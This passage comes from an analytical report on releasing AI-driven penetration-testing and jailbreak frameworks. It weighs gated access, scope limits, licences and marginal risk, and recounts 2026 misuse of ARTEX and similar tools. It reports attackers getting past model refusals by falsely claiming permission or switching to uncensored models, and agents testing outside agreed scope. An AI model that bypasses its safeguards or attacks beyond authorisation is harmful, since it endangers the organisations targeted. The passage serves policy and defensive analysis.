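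Another objection to gating is that it favours large firms. In November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes as a red-teaming model for finding and patching vulnerabilities. OpenAI limited access to vetted defenders, including security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start this gives them. But these companies depend on open-source software whose independent maintainers have no corporate security budget, and those maintainers will face automated attacks when similar models become widely available.

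Those who restrict access can subsidize it for defenders. In September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, reported that OpenAI was offering defenders $1 billion in AI credits. The credits lower the price of access but don't make the vetting easier to pass.

Another answer is to give access to users whose work protects other people. *Asymmetry by Design* prioritises software suppliers and security providers for this reason, and also proposes authorising large numbers of independent researchers to work on open-source software under monitoring. Mozilla's experience suggests that people without access to a model can also benefit. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla, which had access to a preview of Mythos, made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Everyone who updated Firefox received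 the fixes. Unlike Mozilla, however, many smaller projects have no paid staff to check and fix the flaws a model finds.

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests testing as a service for schools, water utilities and others that could not operate an attack system safely. A government or other trusted owner would keep the system closed and run simulated attacks for organisations that asked, as far as its capacity allowed.

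Admitting more users makes a leak more likely. The 2019 outline of the debate raises the objection that if most penetration testers receive an exemption, criminals will eventually get the tools too, and the rules will then restrict only defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* likewise expects attackers to target the organisations that have access. Hosting the system limits the damage, because the host can close an account if its password is stolen but cannot take back a stolen copy of the code.

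## The case for publishing with use limits and built-in brakes

The middle position is to let anyone download the code but restrict it to authorised use, which means testing only systems whose owners have agreed and passing the findings to people who can fix the faults. The author builds limits into the tool to hold users to those terms. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which presents a system for turning published jailbreak papers into reusable tests, takes roughly this position. Its researchers acknowledge that making known jailbreaks easier to run in bulk could help attackers, and they call for a defined scope of authorised testing, a risk review before release, and access conditions that match the risks.

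Unlike gated release, this approach doesn't require a student or a small charity to prove their credentials. But the author loses control of the copies, so most of the limits work only while the user leaves them in place.

### Authorised use as the dividing line

AI safety rules usually treat harm as a failure, which does not suit a tool built to break into systems. Sprocket Security's *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents* points out that a penetration-testing agent works under a contract to cause controlled harm. Whether its use is acceptable therefore depends on the owner's permission rather than on whether it causes damage.

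Permission usually covers particular machines, methods and dates, which testers call the scope. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) notes that a single action outside the scope can breach the boundary agreed with a client. The scope also has to cover connected systems. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* argues for settling the rules before testing an AI system, and asks whether the tester had authority to probe the systems connected to it.

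People who use model-testing frameworks often can't tell whose permission they need. A shop's chatbot may run on a model rented from a developer, so an attack on the chatbot is also an attack on the developer's model. Failure-First, a small project that researches automated jailbreaks, asks whether access to a hosted model amounts to permission to attack it. It reported in March 2026 that most major providers' terms of service did not explicitly address adversarial safety research. Even a tester who wants to comply may therefore not know whether they have permission.

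A program cannot detect the owner's consent directly, so it has to check a substitute, such as an address, a digital signature or a click. The reliability of the check depends on how closely that substitute reflects what the owner wants.

### Releasing the attacker only with the repairer

A more ambitious idea is to publish a framework whose attacks can only lead to repairs, and *RvB* (2026) comes closest to this. In its network experiments, one agent attacks a web application in an isolated test environment and reports the location and cause of any fault it exploits. A second agent rewrites the faulty code. The system then checks that the attack fails and the application still works, and the attacker tries again. The researchers do not release an attacking agent that works outside this loop, and they say their code includes safeguards against running the attacker alone.

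The loop suits defenders, who need repairs more than a list of problems, but it is a weak barrier to misuse. The repairing agent needs a report that explains how to reproduce the attack, and an intruder could use it too. Withholding a standalone attacker also achieves little here, because the network experiments used CAI, an attack framework that is already open source.

### Eight kinds of limit

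Most proposals are less ambitious, and they guard against different problems. In an accident, the tool does something its user did not intend, such as following a link to another company's server. A careless user intends the action but has not checked whether the system's owner agreed. A determined attacker knows the owner has not agreed and will change the code if necessary.

| Limit | What it checks | Who can enforce it | What it mainly addresses |
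|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation notice | Nothing; it states the condition | Nobody directly, though employers and peers may react | Careless users |
| Licence that restricts use | Nothing while the tool runs; it sets legal terms | The copyright holder, through the courts | Careless users, and companies that fear a lawsuit |
| List of permitted targets | Whether each target is on the list | Whoever writes the list and controls the computer | Accidents |
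| Human confirmation | Whether a person approves a particular action | The person running the tool | Accidents |
| Removal of destructive functions | Nothing; the function is missing | The author, until someone adds the function back | Accidents and careless users |
| Accounts and usage caps | Who the user is and how much they have done | The host of a service that the tool needs | Careless users, and attackers who cannot replace the service |
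| Expiring or revocable keys | Whether the user holds a valid permit | Whoever issues the keys, while the tool still checks them | Careless users, such as those who continue after a contract ends |
| Remote kill switch | Whether the author has ordered copies to stop | The author, while the copy still obeys | Accidents and careless users |

Limits are much stronger when the tool stays on its owner's servers, as under structured access. CodeWall's *Safety & Guardrails* describes a hosted testing service that attacks only authorised targets, avoids lasting damage by default and lets the customer stop a test from a dashboard. In a downloaded program, the user can change these settings.

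The fullest list of limits is *APTS*, a standard for autonomous penetration testing from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It has 173 requirements, and the 72 basic ones are meant to ensure that a system stays within scope, stops immediately when told to and keeps a record of its actions. OWASP wrote it for vendors, and for security teams that build or run their own systems. These people already want to control their agents, so the standard does more to prevent accidents than to stop strangers misusing a system they have downloaded. It is still at version 0.1.0 and has no certification body, so vendors may assess themselves.

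### Keeping an agent within its scope

*Beyond Automation* (2026) provides good evidence that honest testers need such limits. In a controlled study, 75% of participants who used a language model tested something outside the agreed scope, compared with 10% of those who didn't. The participants with a model stayed involved throughout, but one broad instruction can set off a series of actions against several targets, and a person can't easily follow them all. The researchers recommend that software check each action against the list of authorised targets and that a gateway block traffic to anything else.

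A weaker method is to put the limits in the model's written instructions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) instructs an attacking agent never to exceed the scope and to get a person's confirmation before deleting data or disrupting a service. In the experiments, however, a person wrote to the agent only once per session, after which it worked without human intervention. Such limits depend on the model following them and on someone being there to respond when it asks for confirmation.

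Caldwell's benchmark measures whether agents obey limits on their scope. It has 30 tasks whose goal agents can reach only by leaving the stated scope, and agents attempt each task with and without that restriction. The unrestricted version shows whether an agent that stayed in scope could have done the task.

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* requires that something other than the model enforce a list of allowed actions, so the limits don't depend on the model obeying them. It also requires a human decision before any irreversible step. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly recommends a destructive-command blocklist that the agent cannot bypass, an emergency stop button, and mandatory human approval for ambiguous or high-risk actions.

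*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a program that combines a target list with time-limited access. The user needs a digitally signed permit that names the allowed targets and has an expiry date. The program rejected permits that someone had altered or signed with the wrong key, and it detected expired ones. Nothing the agent discovered during a test could add a target to the list.

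The researchers also found a serious gap. When they gave the program a main target outside its permit, it still gathered information about that target and recorded the start of the run as allowed. They discovered this by running the program directly, after it had passed 312 automated tests. Even a working permit proves only that the holder of the signing key approved the test. Permits are good evidence of consent if clients issue them, but little more than a reminder if testers can sign their own.

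Some decisions about scope need a person's judgment. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a client who permits tests on every address under its domain except a staging site, where developers try out changes. The agent then finds an address that begins with "internal-staging". A classifier might give a 0.55 probability that this address is in scope, and the program would ask a person to decide. If the program asks only about doubtful cases, the person is less likely to start approving requests without reading them.

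Rate limits in a penetration test stop the agent from overloading the client's systems, while account caps limit how much a stranger can do with a tool. Failure-First recommends that automated jailbreak tools have rate limits, bounds on targets, and complete logs, and that they not score answers in a way that rewards greater harm.

Failure-First is unusually frank about the limits of its tool's safeguards. By default, the tool tests only free models with usage limits, but the project calls this default "a friction gate, not a safety gate" because users can easily choose other models. The tool's logs help people reconstruct an incident but do not prevent one. The project's strongest safeguard, in its own view, is that the tool changes only how a request is framed and never what it asks for, although a later change to the code could undo this without anyone noticing. Failure-First keeps the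 runnable code private despite these safeguards.

The kill switch in OWASP's standard lets the people running a test stop it. A remote kill switch would instead let a tool's author disable copies on other people's computers. Each copy would have to keep checking a server for the author's signal, and the author would have to maintain that server for as long as people used the tool. If the tool couldn't run without the server, an outage would stop honest users too, but if it could, an attacker would only have to block the connection.

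### Why a licence that restricts use is not open source

A licence that allows only authorised testing is not open source under the usual definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. An open source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or restrict the use of the program in a particular field. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* allows a licence to remind users of laws such as export controls, but not to make those laws part of its terms. In its answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative states that an author cannot use an open source licence to stop "evil people" from using a program.

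Some authors restrict use anyway and give up the "open source" label. Civil Software Licenses, a family of licences that effectively excludes the defence industry, concedes that its terms probably do not meet the definition of open source and calls them "civil open source" instead.

The definition also affects limits in the code itself. The Open Source Initiative does not allow licence restrictions that users must take an extra step to lift, such as registering, and it guarantees a perpetual right to fork. A developer can therefore add a login or an expiring key to an open-source framework, but cannot use the licence to stop people from removing it. This applies to garak, PyRIT and promptfoo, which all use open-source licences.

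Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) defends the rule with three arguments. "Hacking" can mean a clever repair as well as a crime, so a ban on it would be vague. A copyright licence is also the wrong tool, because someone who already risks prison for breaking into computers will not worry about infringing copyright. A subjective restriction also makes cautious employees stop to ask a manager or a lawyer, and some will give up even when their use would have been allowed.

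The argument about vagueness is weaker against a clause that requires the owner's permission, which is clearer than a ban on hacking. It still partly applies to hosted models, where testers may not know whose permission they need. The argument about criminals is persuasive when they hide their identity. But a restrictive licence might deter a company that builds a product on someone else's code, because the company is easier to find and has more to lose.

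### A policy without legal force

Red Team AI Benchmark tests how well language models answer questions about offensive security. In *Red Team AI Benchmark v1.9.0*, KL3FT3Z explains why the project added an ethical use policy. Over the previous year, one researcher had used the benchmark as intended, to evaluate 30 models and argue for AI-based defences. But publishers of some "uncensored" models had begun to cite their scores as proof that the models bypassed safety filters. The makers of a closed-source framework had also copied the benchmark into a larger attack toolkit and removed the defensive context.

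KL3FT3Z, who maintains the project, kept the MIT licence and added a line to the project's front page asking people to use the benchmark in authorised red-team labs, commercial security assessments, AI security research and education. KL3FT3Z defines "authorised" as having permission to test the target, and concedes that the policy is "not legally enforceable". The profession is supposed to enforce it through hiring, conference talks, peer review and community opinion.

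The policy makes the maintainer's wishes clear but does not plainly forbid either kind of repurposing. A company could use the closed-source toolkit in commercial security assessments, and the publisher of an uncensored model could describe its tests as AI security research. Legitimate testers and criminals can also both learn from a high score that the model will help with an attack. Pressure from professional peers works only on people who use their real names and care about their reputation.

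A different open-source licence, such as a copyleft one, might have done more about the toolkit. Copyleft licences allow any use, but typically require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence. If the toolkit's makers had distributed their version, they might have had to publish its source code. Outsiders could then have examined it, but more attack code would have become public.

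### Leaving out destructive code

*Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (Bessa, Claro and colleagues, 2026) presents RedShell, a framework whose language models write attack code for Windows computers. The researchers added 1,135 samples of malicious code to an existing collection of 1,127. Because penetration testing should not damage the client's systems, they excluded from the training data any sample that could compromise a target system's integrity.

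Their extended collection still covers password theft and evasion of security software, which were among the categories that grew most. In a simulated ten-stage attack, the researchers asked the model for code to switch off antivirus protection and to steal or forge credentials. They noted that, unlike ChatGPT, the model produced its code without interference from ethical safeguards.

Excluding destructive samples therefore helps honest testers who worry about breaking a client's system. It offers little protection against spies and data thieves, who also want the system to keep running. It may hinder saboteurs, but only slightly, because RedShell builds on general coding models, and removing samples from the later training does not erase what those models learned earlier. The later training also required only one graphics processor, so a criminal group could afford to train a similar model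 on samples it chose.

### Relying on isolation and noise

*Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) describes an agentic offensive framework that can attack flaws in how a program handles memory. A failed attack of this kind often crashes the program, so some commercial testing platforms avoid these flaws. When the framework can obtain a copy of the vulnerable program, it builds a replica of the target and tests its attack there before making a single attempt on the real system. In one experiment, an early version of an attack crashed the program, which would have interrupted the service on a client's live system.

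The replica protects well against accidents, but it also makes the tool more useful to an intruder. Crashes interrupt an attack and can alert the victim, so an intruder, like a tester, has reason to avoid them.

Andreucci and Castiglione's first response to the risk of misuse is that they ran every test with authorisation, on virtual machines cut off from other networks. This protected bystanders during the research, but it does not restrict anyone who later obtains the code. They also restricted access to the supplementary material, which includes the vulnerable test systems and raw logs, but only until formal publication.

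They also offer the reassurance that the tool cannot hide from modern security systems, so they expect a well-defended organisation to detect and stop it immediately. This is plausible but untested, because their experiments deliberately left out active defences. The tool's lack of stealth would not protect a small organisation that nobody is monitoring. Another developer could also add stealth, since its absence is a limitation of the tool rather than a built-in safeguard. They plan to have the tool generate attacks that evade detection, though only inside monitored practice networks.

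### What imperfect limits can achieve

The best argument for imperfect limits is that most of their benefit comes from people who leave them on. A professional tester who tests systems outside the agreed scope could lose a client or face legal trouble, so they have good reason to keep a check that prevents this. The testers in *Beyond Automation* who went out of scope could have benefited from a list of permitted targets, even though a criminal could delete it.

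Limits also show what the author intends. A contributor who reads that a project is for authorised testing knows which additions to offer, and an employer or conference organiser can hold users to that purpose. However, someone selling tools to criminals can copy the same notice, so it proves little about the author's intent unless the tool's design supports it.

Use limits and built-in brakes also make it harder to claim ignorance. A student who runs a scanner against a company's chatbot might honestly believe that anything open to the public is open to testing. That belief is hard to maintain if the program first makes the student confirm that the owner has agreed. Someone who deletes the check has shown that they knew about the condition. Meshed Insights is right that breaking into computers is illegal whatever the licence says, but a notice can still help to show that the user acted knowingly.

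These benefits justify adding limits to a tool that the author would have published anyway, provided the limits do not get in the way of legitimate work. But a tool that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish needs more than these benefits to justify its release. Its limits would have to stop determined attackers, and the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike suggest that this is difficult.

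## How much published frameworks help attackers and defenders

Few people on either side of the publication dispute deny that criminals use published attack frameworks. They disagree about how much difference the frameworks make. The quantity that matters is a release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it.

Investigators can count some of the break-ins that attackers carry out with a published framework. They can only estimate how many the same attackers would have carried out if its author had kept it private, because nobody can observe that.

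That estimate can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a criminal working by hand tries 20 organisations a month and breaks into 10% of them, or two. With a published framework, the criminal tries 400 and breaks into only 2%, or eight. If the criminal would otherwise have kept working by hand, the release added six break-ins a month. But if the criminal would otherwise have built a private tool that tried 300 organisations and broke into 2% of them, or six, the release added two.

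### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, propose three questions for judging whether people are likely to misuse an AI system for a particular purpose:

- Plausibility: can the system do the harmful thing at all, even once? Red teaming is the usual way to find out.
- Performance: how well does the system do it? This covers quality, reliability and cost, and any improvement over other methods, including a person working without the system.
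- Observed use: do people use the system this way in practice? Evidence comes from companies that monitor their users, from investigators and journalists, and from databases of incidents.

Marginal risk is mainly part of the performance question, which compares a framework with other methods. Observed use can't settle that question, because it shows that a framework was useful to an attacker but not whether the attacker had an alternative. Goldstein and Sastry also warn of selection effects, because people try to hide misuse and the cases that come to light may not be typical.

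Goldstein and Sastry designed the test for general-purpose AI systems and left out systems built for one narrow harmful task. An attack framework passes the plausibility stage almost by definition, because it is built to attack. Their suggestion to leave a safety margin still applies, since testers can miss an ability that a better prompt or extra software would bring out. Framework developers need a margin too, because a user can later plug in a stronger model.

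The test covers only harm, but the same questions can be asked about defence: whether the framework can find a fault worth fixing, whether it does so better or more cheaply than other methods, and whether organisations that use it end up safer.

### What ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI do

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released the ARTEX framework on GitHub in the summer of 2026. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, explains how it works. The user names a target and an objective. One language-model agent breaks the objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records machines, weaknesses and progress in a shared graph. It can run on many different models and needs little input once a task has begun.

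CyberStrikeAI also uses AI to plan and carry out penetration tests, and it keeps a record that a person can review and replay. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September 2026. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that it had more than 7,400 GitHub stars and 1,300 forks before ThreatBook removed it in November. ARTEX's developer intended it for authorised testing, and CyberStrikeAI's front page told users to attack only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test.

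### Attacks with agentic offensive frameworks in 2026

Attackers began using ARTEX very soon after its release. According to the FBI, the campaigns had begun by August 2026. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) lists targets in ten industries, including government, finance, defence, energy and healthcare. In early October, the security company CrowdStrike described one of these campaigns, in which attackers stole data from financial institutions (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). Later that month, it reported that an espionage group it calls VAPOR PANDA had used ARTEX with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026).

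Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports findings from other companies. According to Microsoft, Chinese state-backed attackers used ARTEX to attack ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Amazon found groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal the keys that give access to paid AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the model that searched for more keys. Attackers in another campaign used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

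Attackers also used other published frameworks. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers breaches in which attackers used the open-source framework Cairn. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google saw Cairn and a similar framework, PentAGI, in activity against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

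The Russian security company Kaspersky investigated a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. According to The Hacker News, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI for "post-exploitation", the work that follows a break-in, and then took control of entire Windows domains. The framework helped them go further inside these networks, but Kaspersky's finding is not evidence that it helped them break in.

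In November, cybersecurity agencies in Italy and Switzerland warned of automated attacks with ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, followed with *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

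Most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and benefit when customers worry about them. But several companies and governments describe the same tools, and CISA itself responded to incidents. At the third stage of the test, there is strong evidence that criminals and spies use published agentic frameworks.

The number of users is much less certain. Censys, an internet-scanning company, found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels. OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Unit 42 post, reports over 600 hosts for ARTEX and over 1,300 for CyberStrikeAI. The companies may have searched at different times or counted different things. Neither figure separates criminals from penetration testers, who may run the same control panel.

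### What investigators saw and what they inferred

Investigators reconstruct an intrusion from commands, timings, network traffic and whatever the attacker leaves on a server. This evidence can show what happened and how quickly, but seldom how much the attacker already knew or what they would have done with a different tool.

| Subject | What investigators observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
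| Speed | The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours | The FBI concluded that ARTEX greatly shortens the time an attack takes |
| Scale | CISA responded to incidents across several levels of US government and in critical infrastructure | Amazon concluded that small groups can now run several campaigns at once on a scale they previously could not |
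| Skill | Cisco Talos linked ARTEX mainly to financially motivated criminals and to groups with ties to China | The FBI concluded that people with "minimal technical expertise" can run complex attacks on several targets |
| Effect of publication | Attackers used ARTEX within weeks of its release | Cisco Talos concluded that open release and later copies "almost certainly" helped different groups adopt it |

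The inference about scale is the best supported. CISA states that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more routes into each, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise describes attackers' agents working with standard tools. The criminal in the invented example also gained by making more attempts.

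Extra attempts do the most harm to organisations with neglected systems. The FBI noted that ARTEX was good at finding systems that get less attention from security staff, such as supplier portals, old services and staff applications. The frameworks generate a lot of traffic, which gives an organisation with good monitoring a chance to notice and block the attacks. But Greig adds that defenders struggle to keep up with the speed of the attacks even when they are alerted.

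The three-hour figure is harder to interpret because it describes "some" intrusions, presumably the quickest, and there is no matching figure for skilled people attacking the same networks. Cisco Talos estimates that ARTEX shortens work that might have taken a skilled team hours or days. If a skilled team would have needed only a few hours, a three-hour intrusion saved little time on that target, although the attacker may have been working on twenty others at once.

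The inference that novices can succeed with these frameworks is the weakest, although people who want to restrict publication rely on it most. An espionage group that can compromise a software supplier is already skilled, so its use of ARTEX does not show that novices can succeed with it. The Italian agency's warning refers to attackers "with little structure", which describes their organisation and resources more than their knowledge. Novices may well be among the unidentified users, but the published cases do not show how many there are or how often they gain access.

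### Evidence from attackers' own prompts

Cisco Talos has more direct evidence about skill from an earlier study of logs that attackers left behind when using AI coding assistants. The logs contain the attackers' instructions, so the researchers could judge what each attacker understood.

One attacker, who seemed to know little about programming, wanted software for flooding websites with traffic and already appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. The model built a basic version before it began to object, and the attacker then had to persuade it again for each repair. Another operator turned public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. Talos rated this person's programming as novice to intermediate and their skill at running attacks as intermediate. The system collected 3,048 source files, although some of its features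 did not work as described.

From cases like these, Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Novices got software that worked to some extent but could not improve it, while experts built highly effective systems. The company later said that agentic frameworks lower the skill threshold. The two statements are compatible, because a tool can let more people begin an attack and still be far more dangerous when an expert uses it.

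The study concerned coding assistants, however, and a ready-made framework might help a novice more because its author has already made the design decisions that the novices in the logs could not make. But when the framework fails on an unusual network, the novice still has the same trouble working out why.

### The Apereo intrusions

Between 4 and 9 October 2026, an attacker using AI broke into three companies through Apereo CAS, open-source software that lets employees log in once and use many systems. CrowdStrike, which published its findings on 7 December, believes one person carried out all three attacks. The findings are useful here because the attacker left traces of both the AI and the person directing it.

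凤凰网's *黑客疑借AI连续攻破三家企业，一次比一次快* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

| Victim | Duration | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| US logistics company | About three hours | Copied the staff directory, changed four passwords and forged logins for six applications; attempts to gain higher privileges and break out of the isolated environment failed |
| Multinational insurer | 69 minutes | Within about ten minutes, copied some 9,000 of the secret values that generate one-time login codes |
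| US insurer | 74 minutes | Worked out the company's private encryption program in under six minutes and decrypted stored credentials |

Commands arrived in bursts, less than a second apart, which is faster than anyone could type. The attacker paused between stages, with the longest pauses lasting 8 to 21 minutes, and often pursued a different goal afterward. During the first intrusion, someone also cleared the screen before changing stages, which a program working alone would have had little reason to do. CrowdStrike concluded that a person was monitoring and directing the attacks. Lagonsin (2026), in *CrowdStrike warns of AI-assisted attacks on Apereo CAS*, adds that the attacker probably used a language model to write commands, diagnose failures and adjust tactics during the attacks.

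Adam Meyers, head of intelligence at CrowdStrike, told the news site CyberScoop that the operator did more than "point at the target and hit go". In *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026), he describes human guidance as the mark of "a more savvy user" and says it is more worrying because the person brings in additional information.

Much of the speed within each burst must have come from the AI, and it probably did the six-minute work on the encryption program too. The operator seems to have made the changes of direction. CrowdStrike also found that the attacks became faster and more complex, possibly because the operator was learning. But there were only three victims, and differences between their networks could explain some of the change. CrowdStrike did not see the initial break-ins. It inferred from unusual activity on the login servers that the attacker had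 used a flaw that became public on 8 September, so the evidence does not show whether the AI or the operator found the way in.

These logs are not enough to calculate how much the operator and the AI each contributed. That would require tests in which the same operator attacks similar networks without the AI and a novice attacks them with it. Even then, the two contributions might not simply add together, because an expert gets more out of the same model. An expert is not always necessary, since Happe and Cito's Cochise could take over its practice network without one, although it started inside that network.

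The case is also weaker evidence against publishing frameworks than its press coverage might suggest. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker used a customised version of GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, but it identified no published framework. If the operator used private software to direct the model, the intrusions show that a skilled attacker can carry out such attacks without ARTEX.

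### Whether attackers would have managed anyway

Other cases support the view that capable attackers can build what they need. In September 2026 Google described a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and built an attack framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the framework compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. In November Google described a more ambitious system, which it named exploit_agent. The system examined newly published software patches, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that had not yet installed the patches. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, and Otto does not mention a published framework behind it.

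Some evidence suggests that published frameworks do help attackers. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google found that Xantharox, a toolkit that criminals advertised as custom-made, ran on public AI models and open-source tools, including HexStrike AI, a published attack framework. The sellers could presumably have written their own code but used existing tools instead, as state-backed groups did with ARTEX. Attackers who can build a tool but download one instead must gain something, if only time. Saving attackers time was the main argument against publication in 2019.

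These cases suggest that a published framework mainly saves experts time. A less skilled criminal might otherwise have only a private tool that half works, so a published framework could determine whether their campaign succeeds. Published frameworks add less as AI makes private tools easier to build, so the pace of that improvement matters.

Marginal risk also depends on who is deciding. Meyers told CyberScoop that dozens of free or cheap offensive frameworks were available for download. An author can reasonably argue that releasing one more will add little risk, but every author can make that argument, and the frameworks together may add a great deal. Small marginal risk is therefore a better defence for an individual author than for a profession or code host that sets a rule for everyone. It is also a weaker defence for a framework that is clearly better than the rest. Attackers adopted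 ARTEX rapidly, which suggests that they did not regard all frameworks as interchangeable.

### Misuse of model-testing frameworks

Attackers could plausibly misuse a jailbreak tool, since Microsoft's own red team acknowledges that PyRIT can jailbreak a model automatically. It is less clear how much such a tool would help them. In the logs that Cisco Talos studied, most attackers overcame a model's objections with simple methods, often just by claiming to have permission, and the researchers found no sophisticated encoding. One attacker met a refusal and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. A collection of 190 automated tests adds little for attackers who can succeed by falsely claiming permission.

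If developers stop their models from accepting unsupported claims of permission, a stock of tested jailbreaks will become more useful to criminals. The logs came from people careless enough to leave them behind, and more careful attackers may use better methods.

There is little evidence that criminals use model-testing frameworks such as garak, PyRIT and promptfoo. None of the three is among the five misused frameworks that CISA names, all of which are for attacking networks, or among the tools that The Hacker News lists from the Italian and Swiss warnings. The evidence of misuse is much stronger for ARTEX. These omissions do not show that criminals avoid model-testing frameworks, because the agencies were warning about network intrusions and had no reason to list a jailbreak scanner.

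Misuse of a scanner would also be hard to detect. Someone who breaks into a network leaves traces on the victim's computers, but someone who jailbreaks a model may leave traces only with the model's developer. The developer sees harmful requests that could equally come from an honest tester running the same scanner. If the target is an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, nobody else sees the requests. When the resulting text appears in a phishing message or malware, it does not show which program was used to obtain it. For example, ITPro reports that Xantharox relied on jailbroken public models, but this does not show whether the jailbreaks came from a published framework, a chat group or the sellers themselves.

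### Measured benefits to defenders

There is good evidence that attack frameworks can help defenders, but much less that they have made organisations safer. In its account of PyRIT, Microsoft measures only how much faster its team could test, and a company could test faster without fixing anything. A better measure would be the number of faults that the team found only because of PyRIT and that developers then fixed.

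HarmBench goes further by measuring an improvement in defence after a model was trained against a working attack, though only for one small model in a laboratory. Promptfoo's many downloads are evidence that people use it, but not that it improves protection.

Mozilla, working with a restricted preview of Mythos, made almost twenty times as many security fixes to Firefox in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Its experience supports giving defenders powerful tools, but doesn't show that anyone has to publish them.

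The case that agentic offensive frameworks help defenders still rests mostly on plausibility and on how well the tools perform. An agent that can find a forgotten supplier portal for a criminal can also find it for the owner, and Cochise compromised accounts for cents apiece. OffSeq's summary recommends that defenders run the same frameworks on their own networks to find weaknesses first, but it gives no figures for organisations that have done so.

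CISA advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates promptly, strengthen logins, divide up their networks and practise responding to an attack. Its list does not include running an automated attack framework. Meyers also thinks good basic security can stop these intrusions. An automated test could help an organisation decide which of CISA's recommendations to follow first, but one that already has a long list of missing updates may gain more from installing them than from running the test.

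The help that published frameworks give attackers is bound to be better documented than the help they give defenders. A successful intrusion has a victim, and often an investigator publishes a report about it. A company that uses ARTEX to find a weak password and then changes it has no reason to announce this, and nobody can tell whether a criminal would have found the password. The lack of published successes is therefore not good evidence that defenders gained nothing.

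### What would show a net effect

A fair comparison would set total losses from attacks after a framework's publication against the losses that would have occurred without it. The difference would reflect both the extra attacks the framework enabled and the attacks it helped defenders prevent. Researchers can't observe both outcomes, so they would have to estimate these two effects separately.

To measure how much a framework helps attackers, researchers could randomly assign people of different skill levels to attack identical practice networks. One group would have the published framework, and the other could use anything else available, including a coding assistant. The second group needs access to those tools because comparing the framework with no tools at all would overstate its marginal risk. The results would show whether novices gain more than experts, but not how many novices would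 choose to commit crimes.

To measure the benefit to defenders, researchers could randomly divide a large number of small organisations into three groups. One would get the framework, one would get the same tests as a hosted service, and one would get neither. Some months later, independent testers would check every organisation's network and count the faults that had been repaired, not just those reported. If the hosted service helped as much as the framework did, the framework would be valuable to defenders, but there would be little reason to publish its code.

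Comparing attacks before and after a release takes less work but easily misleads. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them) in August 2026, up from a monthly average of about 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. The first known ARTEX campaigns also took place that August. But the increase may have had little to do with ARTEX. Language models were improving over the same period, attackers were building private systems, and CISA does not think the frameworks change which weaknesses attackers target.

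A more convincing study would use dated incidents, classified by framework, to test whether attacks rose most on the kinds of system that ARTEX is good at finding. It would also need an estimate of how many of the exposed control panels belong to authorised testers. CISA and the security companies hold some of the incident data, but the study would need actual counts rather than descriptions such as "numerous".

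## Whether a published framework can be withdrawn

Evidence of misuse usually appears after a framework is released, so an author might plan to publish the code and take it down if attackers abuse it. This plan makes sense only if taking the code down works. In autumn 2026, the owners of two agentic offensive frameworks, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, tried taking their code down.

### The withdrawal of ARTEX

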